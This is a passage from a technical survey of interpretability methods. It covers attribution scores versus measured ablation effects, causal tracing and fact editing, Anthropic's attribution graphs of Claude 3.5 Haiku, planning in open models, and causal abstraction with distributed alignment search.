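where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average in those sentences and $\mu_j$ its average in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to arbitrary. The weight $w_j$ alone is the effect of raising the feature on the probe, and its correlation with the direction of the effect in GPT-2 was 0.41. Scores for individual sentences predicted direction better than the averaged scores did, but still weakly. When Xie and Al-Moubayed removed features that were active in a sentence, the correlation was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network.

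In another test, they made known edits to sentences, either adding a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleting a sentence's only sentiment word. They then used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well the scores identified the features whose activity had changed. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the model usually did respond to them.

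Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. The baseline, which is each feature's average value, may also contribute. Most SAE features are usually inactive, so their average is close to zero. When a deletion switches a feature off, its value moves close to that baseline and the feature gets a small score. Saliency maps had a similar problem with a missing watermark. The study covers one model, one layer, one SAE and one task, so the difference between insertions and deletions may not be general.

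### Testing every connection in a model of fly vision

Some networks have few enough parts that a researcher can measure the effect of each one and compare it with its attribution score. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) did this with flyvis, a neural network whose wiring follows the anatomy of the fruit fly's visual system. Flyvis has 604 classes of connection, each made up of all the connections from one cell type to another. Dhawan intervened on every class in ten trained versions of the model and measured how its perception of a moving pattern changed.

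One intervention set the connection's strength to zero, and another replaced the current it carried with an average from other films. The table compares attribution patching scores with the measured effects, averaged over the ten models and two behaviours.

| Score calculated for | Effect measured by | Rank correlation | AUROC for the 20 largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting to zero | Setting to zero | 0.893 | 0.927 |
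| Averaging | Averaging | 0.872 | 0.970 |
| Setting to zero | Averaging | 0.126 | 0.933 |

The first and last rows use the same scores. These scores predict the effects of one intervention well and the other very badly, because zero and mean ablation can have quite different effects. Dhawan concludes that the problem is mainly a mismatch between the causal question and the score, not a failure of attribution as such. The high correlations in the matched rows support this.

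A mismatched score can still help find the most important connections. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 in every combination, because the connections with the largest effects tended to score highly under any baseline. But even the best score's top 20 included only about 13 of the 20 connections with the largest effects. In the matched averaging test, integrated gradients had correlations of 0.565 and 0.385 for the two behaviours, which was worse than the single gradient. This is probably because its path changed all 604 connections together, while the measured interventions changed them one at a time.

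Even ranking connections by their measured individual effects did not identify a compact circuit. When Dhawan kept only the top-ranked connections and set the rest to zero, the model needed a median of 320 connections to reproduce most of its behaviour. Much smaller sets seemed sufficient when Dhawan instead replaced each removed current with its average on the same film. A search found such a set in 16 of 20 cases, with a median size of 4.5 connections. Only three of these sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output, because the averages themselves had carried information about the film.

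Training the ranking on joint interventions helps to find components that work together. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) start with equal scores for all components of a language model. At each training step they pick a random number $k$, leave roughly the top $k$ components alone, and move the activations of the others towards their values on a contrasting prompt. They then adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. The trained scores give an order in which to add components to a circuit of any size.

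This method has the highest average score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tests for circuit-finding methods, at 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score reflects how much of the model's margin in favor of the right answer remains in circuits of different sizes. It can exceed 1 because a partial circuit may produce a larger margin than the full model. In tests by Arora and colleagues, the learned ranking also outperformed a ranking by the measured effect of patching each component alone, so a component's effect when everything else is intact is evidently a limited guide to its value in a small circuit.

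### Tracing a fact and editing it

Researchers also use measured effects to decide where to change a model's weights. They use causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for the layers where a model recalls a fact. They first add noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which in one example lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, they conclude that those layers carry the fact.

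The ROME method edits a fact by slightly changing the weights of one MLP layer. Its inventors chose early-to-middle layers because causal tracing found the largest average effects there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, outputs correctly. For each fact and layer, the study compared the tracing effect with ROME's success in making the model give a chosen false answer.

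At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

One weakness of these figures is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation between facts for tracing to predict. The poor results at the last layer probably account for much of what the choice of layer explains. But Hase and colleagues found the same with another dataset, another model and other measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. They also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these goals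 and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. It added only about 3% even when the goal was to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject, which closely matches what tracing measures.

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing provide different information. Tracing shows where the activations carry a fact during a run, but an edit at another layer can override it. Suppose layer 10 adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and no other layer affects that answer. An edit that adds 5 to the logit of "Rome" will change the answer whether it acts at layer 5, 10 or 15, so its success at layer 5 doesn't mean that the fact was there. On this reading, the original tracing result is still valid, because restoring those activations did restore the answer, but it was a mistake to infer that those layers must be the best place to edit.

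*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) re-examines a method that makes a language model more truthful by editing 16 of its attention heads. The paper finds that the edits provide no support for the claim that truthfulness is located in those heads, although they appear to be strong evidence for it. If this is right, editing can't serve as an independent test of whether tracing found the right place.

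Another possibility is that causal tracing is too unstable to identify a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 with one wording of the prompt, and to layers 12 and 20 with two others. For the Space Needle, rewording the prompt moved the result from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, and a model might really recall a fact at different depths for different sentences. Either way, these results make it hard to choose one layer to edit from one prompt.

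The connection between causal tracing effects and editing success also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, editing worked over a much wider range of layers, and the correlation was 0.33. Gradient scores and MLP ablation closely agreed with causal tracing in both models, so agreement among the three methods was not enough to predict where editing would work.

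The 0.98 correlation in LLaDA is across layers, while the near-zero correlations in GPT-J are across facts at the same layer, so the results don't contradict each other. A layer can be good for editing on average even if tracing doesn't predict which facts are easiest to edit there.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) provide further evidence in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* that the layer matters more than the individual fact. They edited each fact at every layer, then compared the best layer for that fact with a single layer used for all facts. On one set of questions, GPT-2 XL's accuracy was 0.9993 with the single layer and 1.0 with the best layer for each fact. On WikiBio, a harder dataset, accuracy was 0.826 with the single layer, 0.890 with the best layer for each fact, and 0.689 with the layer chosen by causal tracing.

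Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues estimate the best one from gradients that involve both the old answer and the desired new one. This worked better than causal tracing in their experiments. As in the fly model, a score designed for a particular intervention predicted its result better than one that was not.

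## Attribution graphs in Claude and their checks by intervention

An attribution graph maps, for one prompt, which of a model's internal features influence which others on the way to the output. It is meant to show how components work together, which even an accurate ranking of them doesn't show. For example, a language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph is meant to distinguish these two cases.

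Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known attribution graphs in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

### How a graph is made

Single neurons are poor building blocks for an explanation, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input using only a few active features at a time. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point, whereas a transcoder imitates a step of the computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.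 If $a^{k}$ lists the feature activations at layer $k$ and $W^{k\to\ell}$ holds the weights with which they write to layer $\ell$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k\le\ell}W^{k\to\ell}a^{k}$$

Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

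Substituting the transcoder for every MLP gives a replacement model. On its own it is a rough copy. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement agreed with the original about the most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The researchers therefore build a closer copy for each prompt they study:

1. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and hold these fixed in the copy.
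2. At each layer and token, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as a constant called an error term.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature, input token and error term pushes each later feature and the output.
4. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This usually removes nine nodes in ten.
5. They read the texts on which each remaining feature is most active, give it a label, and group features with similar roles by hand.

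Step 3 is simple because the copy has no curves left between one feature and the next. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between the two. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives input from a Texas feature (activation 2, weight 1.5), a feature for capitals (activation 4, weight 0.5) and an error term worth −1. Its total input is $3+2-1=4$, and the graph divides that total exactly.

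### A correct output from a different mechanism

The error terms guarantee that the copy has the same activations and output as the original on the prompt it was built for, so this match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

Even a transcoder that needed no error terms could have the wrong mechanism. Suppose layer 1 of a network copies the input $x$ into $u$, and layer 2 copies $u$ into the output $v$. A cross-layer feature that reads $x$ at layer 1 and writes it to both $u$ and $v$ would reproduce every activation on every input. But if $u$ is set to 0, $v$ becomes 0 in the original network and stays equal to $x$ in the transcoder's copy. Ameisen and colleagues call a copy mechanistically faithful if it responds to such changes the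 way the original does.

They give a possible example from a real model, a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the country that goes with Copenhagen. When they trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over many layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the Copenhagen features into the first layer. This graph is easier to read, but it hides the back-and-forth between the features, if that occurs in the original model.

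An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change the activation of some features, add the resulting difference to the original model's MLP outputs, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### A capital, a rhyme and a sum

For the question about Dallas, the graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas. Texas features and features for naming a capital then together promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then took California features from the same question about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

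If Haiku had used only a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, the swap should not have produced the capital of California. So the experiment is good evidence that the model can compute a capital from an internal representation of the state. It doesn't show how much of the original answer came through the representation of Texas and how much through the direct path, because a strong enough intervention on one path can outweigh the other.

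The second example is a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" are already active at the line break, before Haiku writes the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there led Haiku to write a different line ending in "habit". Pushing Haiku towards "green" changed the ending only when the researchers intervened at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

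The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which help produce "like". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed that part of the line too. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may lack the relevant features.

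The third example is 36 + 59. One path in the graph estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. Suppressing the features for the 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had kept the estimate but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers.

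The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active outside written sums, such as in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to supply the year, 1995. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36. Replacing this feature with one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. This is a more demanding test than the original sum, because the researchers used an interpretation from one kind of text to correctly predict how the digit would change in another.

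When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had found 95, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. In their view, the model learned to describe addition by imitating human explanations, but learned to add through a separate process in training. The experiments show that Haiku uses a rough estimate, which its description leaves out. They are weaker evidence that it never carries a digit, since a carrying step could be part of the error terms or the attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain.

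### How well perturbations matched the graphs

All three examples are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

The interventions are also less independent of the graphs than they seem. Lindsey and colleagues hold attention fixed and directly set the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so suppressing a feature almost has to change its immediate neighbours as the graph predicts. Only the effects further along, including those on the answer, can contradict the graph. They therefore treat changes in the output as the most important evidence. They also fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

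Another weakness is that, to change an answer, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values or add new ones at several times their usual strength. For example, turning a request for an antonym into a request for a synonym took six times the normal activation. They typically also tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such strong interventions are necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism. These tests can show the direction of an effect, but not its size in an ordinary run.

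Ameisen and colleagues made a more systematic comparison on the 18-layer model. They define the influence of one feature on another by taking the absolute values of the edge weights, scaling each feature's incoming weights to sum to 1, multiplying the weights along each path, and adding up the results. For 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and measured how later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between influence and measured change was 0.72. Both quantities ignore signs, so mistaking promotion for suppression in the graph would not have lowered the correlation.

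They also perturbed the copy and the original in the same way and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.8), but the squared error was already about 40% of the size of the change. The mismatch grew with each layer, especially in the size of the effect. A single edge or short path in a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long path.

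The two papers also describe things that a graph leaves out altogether:

| Missing from the graph | Example |
|---|---|
| Why the model attends where it does | On a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B, but not to how the model knew that B was correct |
| Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce | For a malware request in scrambled spelling, nearly all nodes on the scrambled words were error terms |
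| Inactive features | Familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer, and the graph doesn't normally show what was suppressed |
| General concepts that the transcoder has split up | Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve |

### Rhymes and articles in open models

The Haiku results came from a private model and a private transcoder, so nobody outside Anthropic could repeat them exactly. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced software for building the same kind of graph for models with public weights, and several teams have since looked for planning in those models.

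In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans a word only if some internal representation causes it both to produce that word later and to write a suitable lead-up. This is a stricter standard than finding a future word in the activations. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters reliably chose "an" when it was needed.

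The graphs contained features for "accountant" that promoted features for saying "an". Setting these planning features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many of the mistakes that smaller models made. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models tend to choose anyway. When Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, changing the planning features had much weaker effects, so the plan must work largely through intermediate features, as the graphs indicated.

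Hanna and Ameisen got a different result with couplets. The larger Qwen3 models rhymed more than half of the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom planned far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study using probes, offers some support for planning in larger models, though the evidence is only correlational. It reports that activations at the line break predict the rhyming word especially well in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but not in the smaller ones. Models of similar size can also differ. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active on the line break in Gemma 2 9B, but its counterpart in Llama 3.1 8B is not.

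The most direct check of the "rabbit" experiment is *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which repeated it on open models with several public transcoders. The size of the effect varied by six orders of magnitude across transcoders. The best steering strength ranged from 1 to 25, and the original work had not documented the strength it used. In one setting, swapping a single added feature changed the effect from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. The size of a steering effect is therefore weak evidence of how strongly a model plans. The finding that intervening works only at the line break is more informative because it compares positions under the same settings.

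### Comparing graphs with the original model

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested the two-step question about capitals on a larger scale, labelling features by fixed rules instead of by hand. They ran related prompts through Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, and grouped features by the words on which they were most active. To test the groups, they suppressed those for one state and amplified those for another in the original model. They let attention change in response, so their test predetermined less of the result than the one on Haiku.

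These swaps changed the answer to the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. Swapping random features from the same layers did so in 0.7% of pairs, and swapping the most influential features in the graph, chosen to match the total influence of the labelled groups, did so in 4.2%. One likely reason for the 4.2% result is that many influential features are generic. Lindsey and colleagues note that much of a typical graph represents what kind of question the model is answering. Swapping such features between two questions about capitals would change little.

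The 72.8% success rate is generous because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features for each pair, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the best result. The random sets still failed after a similar search, so the labels clearly carry information. But combining all three groups worked best for only 15% of the pairs. The success rate also varied by subject, from 18.9% for painters' first names to 77.8% for book authors.

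*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method to FLUX.1 schnell, which generates images from text by removing noise in four steps. The model processes words and image patches in two separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains one feature at one denoising step, not a whole image. For each of 86 graphs, Mazur and colleagues ablated each of the 30 most influential features in the original generator and measured the change in the other 29. The average rank correlation between the measured changes and the graph's predictions was 0.68 for graphs explaining image features and 0.55 for those explaining text features. The 0.68 is close to the 0.72 for the 18-layer language model, and both figures ignore signs.

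A graph can predict the ablations fairly well and still leave much unexplained. For image features, the features in the pruned graph accounted for only 46% of the quantity the graph was meant to explain, and error terms accounted for another 30%. For text features, the features in the graph accounted for 84%, but the predictions were worse.

The graphs also implied that edits to text features should work only in the early steps, because the text stream's share of influence fell from 89.9% in the first step to 5.4% in the last. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed the text features for "cat" during the first two steps, the cat disappeared from 72.2% of the images. Suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. The people who judged the images didn't know which edit had produced each one.

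### Usefulness as the standard

Given these gaps, some researchers doubt that a full causal account is the right goal. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a statement favouring pragmatic interpretability. Joshi and colleagues describe this approach as improving methods against measurable proxies for a practical goal, rather than using a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues come close to this view when they compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible.

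Mazur and colleagues studied a case where usefulness is easy to measure. Asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 schnell usually draws a red one, because features on the words "stop sign" promote red. The researchers suppressed a feature for red and three text features, choosing the text features either from the attribution graph or by simpler rules based on activity. They repeated the comparison on two other image generators, finding new features in each. The table covers images in which the object was originally the wrong colour, as judged by an AI model that can read images. Each cell gives the percentage of these images in which the object took the requested colour, then the percentage in which the edit destroyed the object.

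| How they chose the three text features | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (red feature only) | 21.6 / 0.0 | 19.3 / 2.4 | 22.2 / 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 52.3 / 0.0 | 19.3 / 42.2 | 36.4 / 1.0 |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 72.1 / 18.0 | 62.7 / 31.3 | 41.4 / 57.6 |
| From the attribution graph | 79.3 / 13.5 | 81.9 / 7.2 | 65.7 / 33.3 |

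On the first model, the graph was not clearly better for colour than choosing features that are active together with red. An engineer who cares only about that model could reasonably skip the graph, which took about 40 minutes to compute on a high-end processor.

The main objection to the pragmatic view is that a method may stop working when conditions change. Joshi and colleagues point to accurate probes whose directions fail to steer a model reliably, and to circuits that explain a behaviour on test data but are brittle on other data. Similarly, in the table, choosing the features most active on the prompt's words never destroyed an object in FLUX.1 schnell but destroyed 42.2% of them in FLUX.1 dev, which has the same architecture. Using the graph to choose features transferred better between models, but still destroyed a third of the objects in Stable Diffusion.

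A pragmatist can answer that researchers should rerun the test on each new model, since that is how they found the failure. This works for stop signs, where anyone can see the result. Joshi and colleagues see causal methods as a complement that lets researchers state in advance when success on a proxy should carry over. This matters most when people can't test the conditions they care about, as when an auditor looks for a hidden goal that a model might act on only after release. Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic about using graphs in such audits, but they say finding nothing would be only very modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

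## Causal abstraction as a test of whether a network runs a given algorithm

To test for causal abstraction, a researcher writes down an algorithm, says which part of the network should hold each of its intermediate values, and checks whether changing those parts has the effects the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". An attribution graph, by contrast, comes from one run of a model, and researchers decide afterwards what algorithm it suggests.

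### Two causal models and a map between them

The framework treats both the network and the algorithm as systems of equations of Pearl's kind. The network is the low-level model $L$, with a variable for every activation. The algorithm is the high-level model $H$, with a few variables such as "the sum of the first two numbers". A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

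$$\tau\big(L_{i}(x)\big)=H_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

On the left, the researcher runs the network on the input $x$ with the intervention $i$, then translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the input and the intervention, then runs the algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three numbers by computing $u=2(x+y)$ in one unit and then outputting $u/2+z$. The map from this unit to the algorithm's sum, $x+y$, halves the unit's value. On the input (1, 2, 3), setting $u$ to 18 makes the network output $9+3=12$. The map translates 18 to 9, and setting the algorithm's sum to 9 also gives 12.

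Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, build on two earlier definitions. In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues defined an exact transformation, which holds when two causal models agree in this way under matching interventions. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern introduced a stricter relation called constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own part of the network. It has three requirements:

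1. The network's variables fall into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus an optional group that the algorithm ignores.
2. For each group that it doesn't ignore, a function turns the group's values into a value of the corresponding variable.
3. The equation above holds for every intervention on the network that has a counterpart in the algorithm.

The groups and functions together make up the alignment map. A claim that a network runs an algorithm is always relative to such a map.

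### Two ways to add three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test using a network that adds three digits. Algorithm A computes $x+y$ and then adds $z$, while Algorithm B computes $y+z$ and then adds $x$. Both give the same answer on every input, so ordinary testing can't show which one the network runs.

An interchange intervention can test whether a network runs a given algorithm. The researcher runs the network on a base input, but replaces one part's activation with the value it takes on a source input. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. For example, the base input could be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 9).

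| Algorithm | Intermediate value, base | Intermediate value, source | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which stores $x+y$ | 3 | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| B, which stores $y+z$ | 5 | 14 | 1 + 14 = 15 |

If the network outputs 12 after a unit's value is swapped, this is evidence that the unit stores $x+y$. An output of 15 is evidence that it stores $y+z$. If the output stays at 6, the swap had no effect, and if it becomes 18, the unit probably stores the whole sum.

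Some inputs do not distinguish the two algorithms. With the source (4, 5, 6) from Geiger and colleagues' illustration, A gives $9+3$ and B gives $1+11$, so both predict 12. The predictions match whenever $x$ and $z$ change by the same amount from base to source.

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), a measure that *Causal Abstraction* credits to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). It is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

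$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|I|^2}\sum_{b,s\in I}\mathbf 1\big[\tau(L_s(b))=H_s(\tau(b))\big]$$

Here $I$ is the set of inputs, $L_s(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ after a swap from source $s$, and $H_s$ is the algorithm after the same swap. If base and source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a network has two hidden units, $x$ and $y+z$, and outputs their sum. It runs algorithm B, and aligning B's intermediate value with the second unit gives an IIA of 100%. Aligning A's intermediate value with that unit gives only 6.7% over all pairs of inputs. In those 6.7% of pairs, the predictions happen to coincide. Aligning A's intermediate value with the first unit, or with both units together, gives 10%.

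An algorithm can match a network's outputs and activations on every input and still fail the test. For example, suppose a network finds the larger of two positive numbers, $p$ and $q$, using units $r_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)$ and $r_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$ and the output $\tfrac12(r_1+r_2+p+q)$. An algorithm in which the two units record which number is larger and the output copies that number fits every input but fails the test. *Causal Abstraction* presents essentially this case as an example of constructive abstraction.

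A swap shows that the network does not run the proposed algorithm. Let the base be (1, 3) and the source (5, 2). The first number is larger in the source, so after the swap the algorithm should output the first number of the base, 1. In the network, the swap sets $r_1$ to 3 and $r_2$ to 0, and the output is $\tfrac12(3+0+1+3)=3.5$. The rest of the network uses the size of the difference, which the proposed algorithm ignores. An algorithm that adds the difference to the sum and halves the total correctly predicts 3.5.

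### Swapping directions instead of neurons

In these examples each intermediate value has its own units, but a trained network may spread a value over many neurons that also carry other values. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that answers "true" only if two inputs, $p$ and $q$, are both 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

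$$h_1=0.94p-0.34q,\qquad h_2=0.34p+0.94q$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The algorithm under test stores $p$ and $q$ separately and then checks that both are 1.

With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), swapping the stored value of $p$ should change the answer to "true". But swapping $h_1$ gives $0.60+0.94=1.54$, so the network still answers "false". Undoing the rotation first makes the two coordinates exactly $p$ and $q$. Swapping the first coordinate and reapplying the rotation then gives $0.60+1.28=1.88$, and the network answers "true".

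Swapping $h_1$ fails on only this one of the 16 pairs of inputs, so the wrong alignment has an IIA of 94%. The algorithm answers "false" after most swaps, so a network that always gave that answer would score 75%, and an IIA therefore means little without a baseline.

In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it:

1. Choose a place in the network, such as one token's vector at one layer, and the number of directions to assign to each variable of the algorithm.
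2. Run the network on a base and a source, and save the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$.
3. Rotate both vectors with an orthogonal matrix $R$, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, and rotate back.
4. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.
5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network's weights unchanged, and repeat with many pairs.

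If $P_1$ keeps the coordinates to be swapped and $P_0$ keeps the others, the new activation is

$$h_{\text{new}}=R^{-1}\big(P_0Rh_b+P_1Rh_s\big)$$

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis and allows any learnable invertible function in place of the rotation.

DAS searches for directions that produce the predicted outputs, so it may find some that the model doesn't normally use. This risk grows as the map becomes more flexible. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to random networks that did no better than chance on their task. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input.

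### Word relations in BERT

Early work on causal abstraction used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built a set of 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "flowers" and "plants". Holding flowers entails holding plants, but "not" reverses the direction, so not holding plants entails not holding flowers. A simple algorithm solves every pair by finding the relation between the two words and reversing it if the sentences contain "not".

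A BERT model trained on standard inference data got 94.4% of the pairs without negation right, but only 2.2% of those with negation. After further training on some of the negated pairs, it got 90.0% of the remaining negated pairs right, even though their key words had not appeared in that training. On large subsets of the data, swapping its activations then had the effects that the algorithm predicts.

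In the 2023 DAS study, Geiger and colleagues returned to this task with a BERT model that solved it perfectly. They looked for two variables, the relation between the words and the presence of negation. At layer 9, they found 256 directions for each variable that together gave an IIA of 1.00. The closest alignment with single neurons scored 0.51. They report a best score of 0.60 from a brute-force search over groups of neurons, but the same row of figures appears in their results for a different task, so the 0.60 may be a copying error. The DAS scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training data, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

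They then applied a second rotation to the directions that seemed to hold the relation between the words. It separated out a part that identified one of the words, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They conclude that BERT was storing the identities of the two words at this layer, not their relation.

The algorithm passed the test anyway because copying both words from the source also copies their relation. Constructive abstraction permits this because the map may translate many word pairs into the same relation. The algorithm still correctly summarizes how swaps affect the answer, but the perfect score does not mean that BERT had already computed the relation by layer 9.

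The same check gave a different result for a small network that judged whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal. DAS found directions that represented whether the first pair was equal, but attempts to extract the first object's identity from them scored 0.50 to 0.51, which is chance. The network seems to have computed whether the objects were equal and discarded their identities.

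### Price limits in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended DAS to learn how many directions each variable needs and applied it to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, such as $3.50 between $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly. The table gives the highest IIA at any place they searched and the approximate score with a random rotation.

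| Intermediate value in the algorithm | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The pair of limits | 0.72 | 0.60 |

They conclude that Alpaca compares the amount with each limit. The first two algorithms are compatible because they differ only in that the first leaves the upper comparison to the final step. IIA can exceed the model's accuracy of 0.85 because a swap sometimes corrects one of the model's mistakes.

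The best evidence comes from tests on new prompts. Wu and colleagues trained the rotation on one pair of limits and tested it on another, with IIAs of 0.94 and 0.95. A rotation trained on prompts that ask for "yes" or "no" scored 0.83 on prompts that ask for "True" or "False". When they ran the search on a model of the same design with random weights, the IIA reached 0.69 at some tokens, close to the 0.66 they would get by always giving the most common answer, but it dropped to zero on every transfer test. A high IIA on the original task could therefore be partly an accident of the search, but an accident is a much less likely explanation for the transfer results.

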